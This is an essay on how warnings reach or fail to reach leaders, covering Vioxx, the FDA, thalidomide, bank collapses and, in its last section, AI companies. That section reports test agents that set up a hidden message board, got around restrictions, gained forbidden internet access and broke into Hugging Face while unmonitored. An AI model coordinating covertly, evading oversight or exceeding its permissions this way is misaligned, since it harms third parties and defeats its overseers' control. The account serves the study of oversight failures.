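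Merck paid about $21 million for the report. A lawyer with no part in the Merck cases said of Martin's firm, "We're not paid to be impartial." According to Claims Journal (2006), nobody directly asked the investigators whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck, because the firm relied on their professional duty to disclose any. But William Bowen, who chaired the directors' committee, said that an earlier corporate investigation he had worked on with Martin produced unfavourable findings.

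The two verdicts can be partly reconciled. Scolnick's emails show that he suspected harm in 2000 and that by 2001 he thought Merck's data could not settle the question. They do not show that he knew Vioxx killed people. But executives can sincerely believe a comforting explanation and still be at fault for not testing it, especially when it protects a product worth billions. As at Thiokol, the people who suspected danger had to prove it before anyone would stop. Merck's board investigated only after the drug was withdrawn. A later Delaware ruling gives boards a reason to ask sooner, because it let shareholders sue the directors of Clovis Oncology for ignoring warnings about a drug trial.

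### The FDA's own dissenter

The FDA had similar trouble with warnings from its own staff. Before it approved Vioxx, one of its reviewers wrote that the drug posed a theoretical risk to the heart and that settling the question would take more data. Merck sent the agency the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not mention them until April 2002. The label then listed the heart risk under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings".

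David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, began a study with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. The researchers examined the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival drug, those on high doses of Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk.

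In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster concluding that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He described what followed to a Senate committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. His managers pressed him to change the conclusion and, he said, in effect threatened to keep him from presenting the poster. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. On 22 September a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor", and eight days later Merck withdrew the drug.

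Graham blamed the FDA's structure as well as its managers. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about problems afterwards, so to act against the drug it would have had to admit that its own decision looked wrong. Graham's own office could only try to persuade it. He also objected to the standard of proof. The FDA protected patients by requiring 95 percent certainty that a drug worked before approving it, but it then favored the drug by requiring the same certainty of harm before acting.

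He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40 percent of the victims had probably died. He got this range by applying the risks in Merck's two trials to the number of people taking the drug. His study with Kaiser had produced a much lower figure, nearly 28,000.

Sandra Kweder, the acting head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, answered for the agency at the hearing (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). She said that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model, and that equal numbers of patients had died in VIGOR's two groups. She also pointed out that Vioxx was the only drug of its kind with a proven benefit for the stomach, and that Graham had been able to present his poster after all. In her view, the FDA had reasonable grounds to doubt that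 VIGOR's results applied to ordinary doses, because two placebo trials in elderly people and a large arthritis trial at a lower dose had shown no sign of heart trouble.

Kweder was right that Graham's totals depend heavily on which study one starts from. But nobody can identify the people a common side effect has killed, so a model is the only way to count them. VIGOR was also too small for a comparison of deaths to show much. The arthritis trial she cited lasted only three months, while the danger in APPROVe took 18 months to appear.

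She told the senators she did not object to an independent drug safety office. Congress did not create one, but in 2007 it gave the FDA power to order label changes and new studies after approving a drug. The agency no longer had to spend more than a year negotiating with a company over a label.

### Could patient records have settled it sooner?

Graham's study took nearly three years. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, March 2026) tested how soon the records of British doctors could have revealed the danger. It covered 3,218 Vioxx users who later had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. For nearly all of them, it compared their use of the drug in the three months before the event with their own use in earlier periods. Over the drug's whole time on the market, current use was associated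 with an 83 percent higher risk. The association was already statistically significant in May 2001, two years after the launch.

When the researchers instead compared these patients with similar Vioxx users who had stayed well, the increase was only 18 percent and took three years to detect. The first method's early estimate of a nearly fourfold risk is probably too high, because use of a new drug tends to grow after launch. Patients were therefore more likely to be taking Vioxx in any later period, whether or not it was harming them.

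By May 2001 Scolnick had suspected the danger for over a year, so Merck's leaders would have learned little new from the British records. The records could have been more useful to the FDA. Kweder said the agency had not recognised a problem at the usual doses until APPROVe, but the records showed about the same increase below 25 milligrams a day as above it over the full five years.

### Thalidomide and the power to say no

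Forty years before Graham's testimony, another FDA scientist was in a much stronger position. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time.

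Merrell repeatedly complained to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling its application to sell thalidomide, and to her superiors. In early 1961 she read a British report that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. David Graham of the FDA later told the Senate that an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children had been born overseas with such defects.

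Kelsey did not predict the birth defects, but she did not need to, because the law required the company to satisfy her before it could sell the drug. Her task was also easier because the FDA had not yet approved thalidomide, so nobody there had to admit a mistake.

Her refusal did not protect everyone, because Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval and tightening the rules on trials.

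### Committees that see the results first

During most large trials, the company is not supposed to know which group is doing worse. An independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of outside doctors and statisticians, periodically reviews the unblinded results and can advise the company to stop the trial. People who do not work on the product are therefore the first to judge whether it is dangerous.

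The committee has to avoid stopping a trial because of a chance result. If it looks at the data five times and uses the usual 5 percent threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at early looks. Graham told the senators about the asthma drug Serevent. An early look at its trial suggested serious harm with about 97 percent certainty, but the trial's rules required stronger evidence. Few patients were joining the trial, the company cancelled it, and the drug stayed on the market.

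Stopping a trial too readily also has a drawback. In *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006), the cardiologist Steven Nissen criticised the decision to end an Alzheimer's prevention trial early after the news about drugs like Vioxx. He argued that nobody could interpret the data reliably because the trial had been stopped without rigorous procedures.

VIGOR also had a committee, whose members saw heart problems mounting among Vioxx patients and let the trial continue. They later said they could not tell whether Vioxx or naproxen was responsible. Several experts interviewed by the broadcaster NPR thought the committee should have stopped the trial, according to *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's investigation at length.

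NPR also found that the committee was not very independent:

- Its chairman, Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post.
- A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private discussions, and wrote the minutes.
- In December 1999 the committee asked for an analysis of the heart problems as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait, then proposed counting only those reported by a date one month before the trial ended. Weinblatt agreed, and this is how the three heart attacks dropped out.
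- Soon afterwards, while some patients were still taking their pills, Weinblatt signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days at $5,000 a day.

Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgement and that the committee's work was finished when he signed. Merck's lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. The committee that recommended stopping APPROVe had an easier decision because that trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. A more independent committee might not have stopped VIGOR, but it would probably have produced an honest count sooner.

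Even a properly independent committee only advises the company, which usually chooses and pays the committee's members. The company also decides what to compare the drug with, and in the VIGOR trial that choice limited what anyone could conclude.

### A named person responsible for safety reports

The European Union also makes an individual responsible once a drug is on sale. Every company that sells medicines there must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of a drug's harms in use. This person must live and work in the EU and is personally responsible for setting up and running the system that collects reports of suspected side effects and sends them to regulators within legal deadlines. Under EU guidance, this person needs enough authority to influence how the company does this work.

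The holder is still the company's employee or contractor, though, and depends on other departments to pass reports on. In 2012 British inspectors discovered that Roche, despite having a qualified person throughout, had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from a programme for patients in the United States, including some 15,000 reports of deaths. Many of those patients had been seriously ill, and European regulators later concluded that the reports did not change the balance of benefit and risk for any of the drugs.

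A qualified person would have helped even less with VIGOR. The FDA already had the trial's results and disagreed with Graham about what they meant for patients on ordinary doses. A qualified person can make sure regulators receive such results, but cannot take the drug off the market or order the trial that would settle the disagreement.

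## Why did bank boards learn of fatal risks so late?

Large banks employ risk managers whose whole job is to measure and report danger. They set limits on how much the bank could lose on a client or a type of asset, and when a position breaks a limit, they have the sort of clear, numerical warning that Boisjoly lacked. Even so, the leaders of several banks heard about ruinous risks very late, or did little when they heard.

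| Bank | Who had the warning | When it reached the top |
|---|---|---|
| HBOS | Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk | 2004, by Moore's account, shortly before the chief executive dismissed him |
| Citigroup | Richard Bowen, a mortgage executive, from mid-2006 | 3 November 2007, in an email to four senior executives |
| Lehman Brothers | Finance staff from 2007 or earlier, and the outside auditors by June 2008 | The directors apparently never heard it before the bankruptcy in September 2008 |
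| Credit Suisse | Risk staff, from spring 2020 | 24 March 2021, two days before the client defaulted |

### Lehman's missing $50 billion

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the court appointed Anton Valukas to find out why. CNNMoney (2010) reports his finding that Lehman "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls". According to The Independent's summary of his report, Lehman's managers chose to "double down" in 2007 as the mortgage market worsened, hoping to profit when it recovered. They raised the firm's overall risk limit, decided not to enforce a cap on single deals, and left some investments out of the tests that estimated how much a crisis would cost the firm. They also sidelined the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and moved her that year to a job dealing with regulators.

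The directors knew that Lehman had too much debt because managers repeatedly gave them presentations on reducing it, but none of the presentations mentioned how Lehman was making its debt look smaller. Banks often borrow cash for a few days by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back, and they record the deal as a loan. In Lehman's version, called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and used the difference to justify recording a sale instead of a loan. Lehman took the securities off its balance sheet this way just before the end of the quarter and used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days after the quarter ended, it borrowed again and bought the securities back. It did this with $38.6 billion of securities at the end of November 2007 and $50.4 billion at the end of May 2008. Martin Kelly, the financial controller, told two successive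 finance chiefs that the practice could damage Lehman's reputation if it became known.

On 16 May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, wrote to senior managers with six complaints about the accounts. One was that the bank did not value tens of billions of dollars of hard-to-sell assets realistically. The board's audit committee wanted every allegation investigated and brought in the outside auditor, Ernst & Young. When two of its partners interviewed Lee on 12 June, he also told them that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. His letter had not mentioned this, and one of the partners wrote it down.

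Ernst & Young spoke to the audit committee the next day and attended two more of its meetings in July, but never mentioned the $50 billion. The agenda in Lehman Brothers' *Audit Committee Meeting* (2008) set aside 10 of the 75 minutes on 22 July for the review of Lee's letter. The directors did not receive the written report until that meeting. According to the report, the review had found no material issues.

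The lead auditor later said he did not recall Lee raising the matter. In a statement quoted by Compliance Week, Ernst & Young blamed the bankruptcy on "a series of unprecedented adverse events" in the markets and pointed out that its last full audit covered the year to November 2007. The directors disagreed about how much the omission mattered. Sir Christopher Gent told Valukas that the sum was large enough for the committee to hear about and investigate, while Henry Kaufman did not think $50 billion was significant. Knowing about the $50 billion would have given the directors three months, with a truer picture of the firm's debts, to raise money or look for a buyer, though it would not have made Lehman's property loans any easier to sell.

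Lehman's directors had much less time to deal with its shortage of cash. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity* reports that on 10 September the finance chief, Ian Lowitt, told investors that the firm's position "remains very strong" and cited a reserve of $42 billion. An internal analysis the evening before had found that Lehman could easily sell only $25 billion of it. At a meeting on 14 September, the directors learned that other banks held much of the reserve as collateral, and at the end of the meeting they voted to file for bankruptcy.

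### Citigroup and HBOS: the people who objected

Lee's most important warning went no further than the auditors. Richard Bowen's warning reached the top of Citigroup, but only after more than a year. In mid-2006 he found that over 60 percent of the mortgages one Citigroup business was buying and reselling did not meet the bank's standards, according to Newsday. A borrower may still repay such a loan, but Citigroup risked having to buy defective loans back from investors. Bowen sent his managers weekly messages about the problem, CBS News reports.

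On 3 November 2007, Bowen bypassed his managers and emailed Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary and one of Citigroup's most senior figures, along with the finance chief, the senior risk officer and the chief auditor. *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (Bowen, 2010) quotes his warning of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses" and his request for an investigation by people from outside his own group. The email came at a bad time, because Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, resigned the next day over mortgage losses.

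Bowen testified that he did not know whether anyone acted on the email. EdgeProp quoted a Citigroup spokeswoman as saying the bank had "promptly and carefully reviewed" his concerns and taken corrective action. Bowen says the share of defective mortgages rose above 80 percent in 2007. That figure is better evidence of how managers treated his earlier warnings than of how the bank responded to the email, because most of the year had passed before he wrote to Rubin. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Citigroup demoted Bowen and drove him out, and the US securities regulator spoke to him in 2008 but never followed up.

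Prince later apologised that his team "could not see the unprecedented market collapse that lay before us" (Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*). Most bankers could not see it either, but no one needed to foresee a collapse to see that most of the loans failed the bank's own tests.

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS from 2002 and reported to the finance chief (Moore, 2009, *Paul Moore's memo in full*). He thought the bank was growing too fast, and objected. According to Fraser, a journalist who covered the dispute, Moore says the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004 after Moore presented research to the board's audit committee.

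HBOS denied punishing Moore for speaking up. In evidence reported by The Herald, Crosby said there was "no way" that the bank had removed Moore for being a source of challenge. He relied on a 2005 report by the accountants KPMG, which he called "completely independent". KPMG found for the bank, but its position was awkward because it was HBOS's auditor and had employed Moore until 2002.

The regulator's findings are more useful than either man's account. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had known about weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002, according to Compliance Monitor. In December 2004, a month after Moore says he lost his job, the FSA found that the risk department still lacked the influence it needed over the business. So Moore was right about the department's weakness, whatever the reason for his dismissal. FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* calls the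 FSA's approach "deficient". Crosby later became the FSA's deputy chairman, and resigned in February 2009 when Moore's memo became public. By then Lloyds had rescued HBOS, and the merged bank had received £17 billion of public money.

### Archegos: discussed for six months, then $5.5 billion gone

After the lessons of the crisis had supposedly been learned, Credit Suisse had more than a year to deal with a single client, Archegos. The investment firm's owner, Bill Hwang, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud on behalf of an earlier version of the firm. Archegos made large bets on a few companies through swaps, in which Credit Suisse paid it any gains on a company's shares and collected any losses from it. Archegos put down a deposit, called margin, in case it could not pay.

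In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut Archegos's margin on new swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent, and it fixed the margin in dollars at the start of each swap. Archegos put down $7.50 for a swap on $100 of shares. If the shares doubled, the same $7.50 covered $200. If the shares then fell by a tenth, Archegos owed $20, and if it could not pay, the bank had $7.50 to set against the loss.

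Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors, traces what the staff saw and did:

| When | What staff could see | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential losses over 10 times the $20 million limit | Kept the margin as it was |
| July 2020 | An $828 million loss in a simulated crash, against a limit of $250 million | Discussed higher margins, then let the matter drop |
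| September 2020 | Nearly twice the limit, even in a milder simulation | Asked for an update at some future meeting |
| Early 2021 | A more concentrated portfolio and a lower credit rating | Raised both limits |
| 8 March 2021 | Positions of about $20 billion, when the next-largest client had $5 billion | Decided to ask for $250 million if talks on margin stalled |
| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos putting off those talks | Paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its spare margin |
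| 24 March 2021 | Archegos unable to pay what it would owe the next day | Told the investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer |

The last two people in the table said they had never heard of Archegos before that evening. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than 300 times the $17.4 million it had earned from the client in 2020.

Some people did object. The analyst who covered Archegos told a supervisor that the business's own risk team lacked people with "a backbone", and he later worried that other banks might force Archegos to sell. The head of that team was a former salesman whose clients had included Archegos. Others had stopped trusting the warnings. After the bank changed its model in January 2020, the estimates of potential loss fluctuated so much that staff tended to respond to a breach by asking whether the number was wrong. It also reassured them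 that Archegos had always paid on time, much as safe flights reassured NASA's managers.

The most instructive failure was in a committee that Credit Suisse set up to prevent such losses after another fund cost it $214 million in March 2020. The committee met monthly to examine clients whose risks were large compared with the income they brought in, and Archegos was on its first agenda. The investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired the committee and its head of equities was a member, but neither told his own boss about the case. Under the committee's rules, a case went up to the investment bank's chief executive only if the members could not agree, so the rule would miss any danger that the whole committee underestimated. The members agreed on a weak plan for Archegos, and the case went no further.

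The group's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated," according to Fortune (2021). The papers of four other risk committees mentioned Archegos 45 times, usually in a crowded list, but the minutes record a discussion of it at only eight meetings. The figures in those papers were four to six weeks old. The directors' papers mentioned Archegos once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix.

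Paul, Weiss conducted more than 80 interviews with current and former staff, but it worked for the bank's directors. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* notes that US rules required a chief executive or board to review quarterly risk reports on the units that held the swaps, and that the investigators did not mention these reports. The group's finance chief, David Mathers, was also chief executive of those units. If he read such reports, the warning may have reached more senior people than the investigation suggests. Credit Suisse removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg.

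### Why did the warning travel at Goldman Sachs?

In mid-2006 the investment bank Goldman Sachs also stood to lose heavily if subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) went bad. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee's report, puts the bank's holdings in the billions of dollars. That December the mortgage department had a run of daily losses. On 7 December its head, Daniel Sparks, wrote to a colleague that one set of trades was now "basically flat to down" over its whole life, and that the traders had been stubborn and their positions too big. His email is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Footnote Exhibits*.

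A week later the finance chief, David Viniar, met the department's senior staff, reviewed their holdings and told them to offset the risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an email that summarised a December meeting with Viniar and included the phrase "let's be aggressive distributing things", meaning that the department should sell. By February 2007 Goldman had gone beyond cutting its exposure and had a net bet of about $10 billion against mortgages, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

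Goldman valued its positions every day at market prices, so when subprime bonds fell, the loss appeared in the accounts almost at once. Sparks could point to that loss and did not have to convince anyone that a disaster might happen one day. Controllers who did not answer to the traders checked the values, which made it hard for a trader to keep using last month's price. Lehman's managers, by contrast, were reluctant to sell property assets cheaply, partly because the sale would have cast doubt on the values they had given the rest.

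The path was also short, because Sparks could talk to the finance chief directly and sat on a firm-wide risk committee of about 30 people that met every week, according to The Wall Street Journal (2007). At Credit Suisse, the two heads of the business that dealt with Archegos were not invited when the bank's committee discussed it.

Goldman's example is less helpful for tail risks than it looks, because its managers reacted to money they had already lost. Credit Suisse had daily prices too, but the shares Archegos held kept rising until the final week, so the prices were reassuring while the danger grew. Goldman's remedy was also unusually easy. It could sell some of its holdings within days, losing little if the alarm proved false and leaving the buyers with the losses if it proved true. NASA had no similar way to shed part of the risk of a shuttle launch.

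### Do powerful risk managers make banks safer?

These banks are famous because of how their stories ended, so they cannot show whether independent risk managers help in general. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, looked for an answer in a much larger group. They took the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things:

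- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

They combined the answers into a single score using principal component analysis, which weights the six measures so that the score captures as much as possible of what they have in common. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. This averaged 4.7 percent across the whole sample.

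Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period, a bank with a higher score one year tended to have lower tail risk the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for its size and for fixed differences between banks.

This does not prove that the risk managers made the difference. A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case giving a reckless bank the same officer would change little. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that had high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain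 the whole effect, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

The score also measures the chief risk officer's rank and pay, which are only rough signs of whether anyone listens. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. Credit Suisse had one for the group and another for the investment bank, and the latter attended both discussions of Archegos.

### Silicon Valley Bank: everyone had the list

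Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It collapsed in March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised it, blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also criticised its own staff for not fully appreciating how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. When staff did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make sure the bank fixed them "quickly enough" (as reprinted by Finadium). The review also blamed looser rules and a change in supervisory policy.

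Supervisors had recorded the weaknesses they found at Silicon Valley Bank and told the bank to fix them. It had 31 such warnings open when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks. The warnings therefore failed at the fifth step, and a better reporting line would not have prevented that. Similar banks stayed in business with open warnings, so a banker could easily come to see them as a normal part of being supervised. Nothing obliged Silicon Valley Bank to stop growing until it had dealt with its warnings.

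## What has happened to staff warnings at AI companies?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI staff had seen agents get around restrictions as early as May. Credit Suisse's risk managers could point to a limit that Archegos had broken, but OpenAI was still working out which kinds of behaviour its staff must escalate even after the break-in.

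### Who knew what before the breach

In August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, with dates for much of what its staff saw and did:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden access to the internet | No recorded response |
| 27 June | Responders to an automated alert traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
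| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of an internal system, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered | Took the system offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Nothing, while agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
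| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity | Stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence pointed to OpenAI's own agents | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The same | Told the public |

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI made the connection.

OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public record of who knew what in May, June and the first days of July is OpenAI's own. That record is unflattering enough to OpenAI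 to be credible, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it is complete.

### Where the warning was lost

The first step worked. A team noticed the message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert a month later.

The second step failed on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test could continue. There was some basis for that advice. The test measured whether agents could find and exploit security flaws, so an alert about hacking could have been a normal result. But the responders had also found agents using one of OpenAI's own systems to exchange messages and move around the network, which was not part of the test.

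What happened to that finding is less clear. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that eight days later its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Perhaps nobody had told those leaders, in which case the warning failed at the third step. Or perhaps someone had mentioned the board in an account of the June alert without conveying why it mattered, in which case the warning failed at the fourth.

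Either way, the leaders dealt with a break-in to one internal system. They had the system rebuilt, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and let testing resume. The repair did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate in getting around restrictions, and on 8 July the agents set up a second message board.

Stopping the one test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, which came out of later tests. Suspending all such tests until someone understood the message board probably would have. Acting in May could have done even more, because OpenAI trained the model that drove the intrusion during the weeks when agents had both the board and unauthorised internet access, and that model may have learned from them. The sighting in late May was probably the most valuable warning, but OpenAI has not said which team made it or whom the team told.

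OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that misbehaviour by a model does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it can take several specialist teams to recognise. Vaughan called the same difficulty at NASA "structural secrecy". OpenAI is adding a protocol for escalating misbehaviour by its models. Its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at board level, reviewed the fixes after the breach, but OpenAI does not mention either body in its account of events before it.

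### Two emails about monitoring

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. In Business Standard's reprint of the article, the workers said that the company added no security measures.

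The executives evidently answered the warning, although the headline uses the word "ignored". If the account is right, the warning reached people with authority and they overruled it, so a better channel would not have helped. The warning from Thiokol's engineers had also conflicted with a launch date.

According to an AI-generated summary of the New York Times article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The executives may have had reasons that the short reply did not mention. Testing is how a company learns what a model can do, so slow testing also creates safety risks.

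OpenAI's own investigation supports the two employees on the main point, though. The company uses an automatic review system to monitor agents in its products, but had not applied it to the models in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on records from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block an agent's actions, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unmonitored.

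People outside the company also had trouble being heard. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI at first disregarded them.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny any deliberate wrongdoing and describe what each of them had been doing:

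- Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation. He says that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
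- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. Its public statement said that a thorough investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team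 members*, 2026).

Both sides agree that the stated issue was the handling of information, but they disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while according to the letter, "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. OpenAI had good reason to guard its secrets, especially after a security failure, and employers often avoid publishing the details of a dismissal. The three also had an interest in presenting their conduct as routine.

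Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. But the letter does not describe a specific internal warning that OpenAI punished. It describes a workplace where staff could raise concerns and disagree openly, and expresses concern for that culture's future. The evidence therefore mostly concerns the freedom to work with outsiders, which matters because METR's investigators depended on people like Korbak to explain what they were looking at.

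Whichever side is right, remaining staff who cannot tell which conduct led to a dismissal will probably avoid anything that resembles it, including frank conversations with outside evaluators. The letter's three signatories say this has already happened, but they are hardly neutral witnesses and were no longer inside the company to see it. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with safety organisations, to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, and not to make its models any harder to monitor. A clear written rule on working with safety organisations would also help OpenAI, because the company could then show when someone had broken it.

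### A warning that chief executives signed

General concerns about AI have reached the people in charge with little difficulty. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that work.

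The website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

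Executives heard this warning, understood it and signed it, so by the usual test it was a success. But they could sign without changing anything at their own companies, because the statement does not ask any developer to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

The signatories argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, who may be less careful, so only a government can make slowing down safe for any of them. On this view, the executives are not the ultimate decision-makers, and the statement is an escalation from the whole industry to Washington. The argument is serious, but a company does not need a treaty to monitor its own tests or to stop one when an alert comes in. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines,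 commented when he signed that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Many people signed a statement anonymously even though their own bosses had also signed it. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Not all of them necessarily feared their employer, since some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But the figure suggests that an executive's signature does not make everyone comfortable speaking openly.

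### A resignation, then calls to slow down

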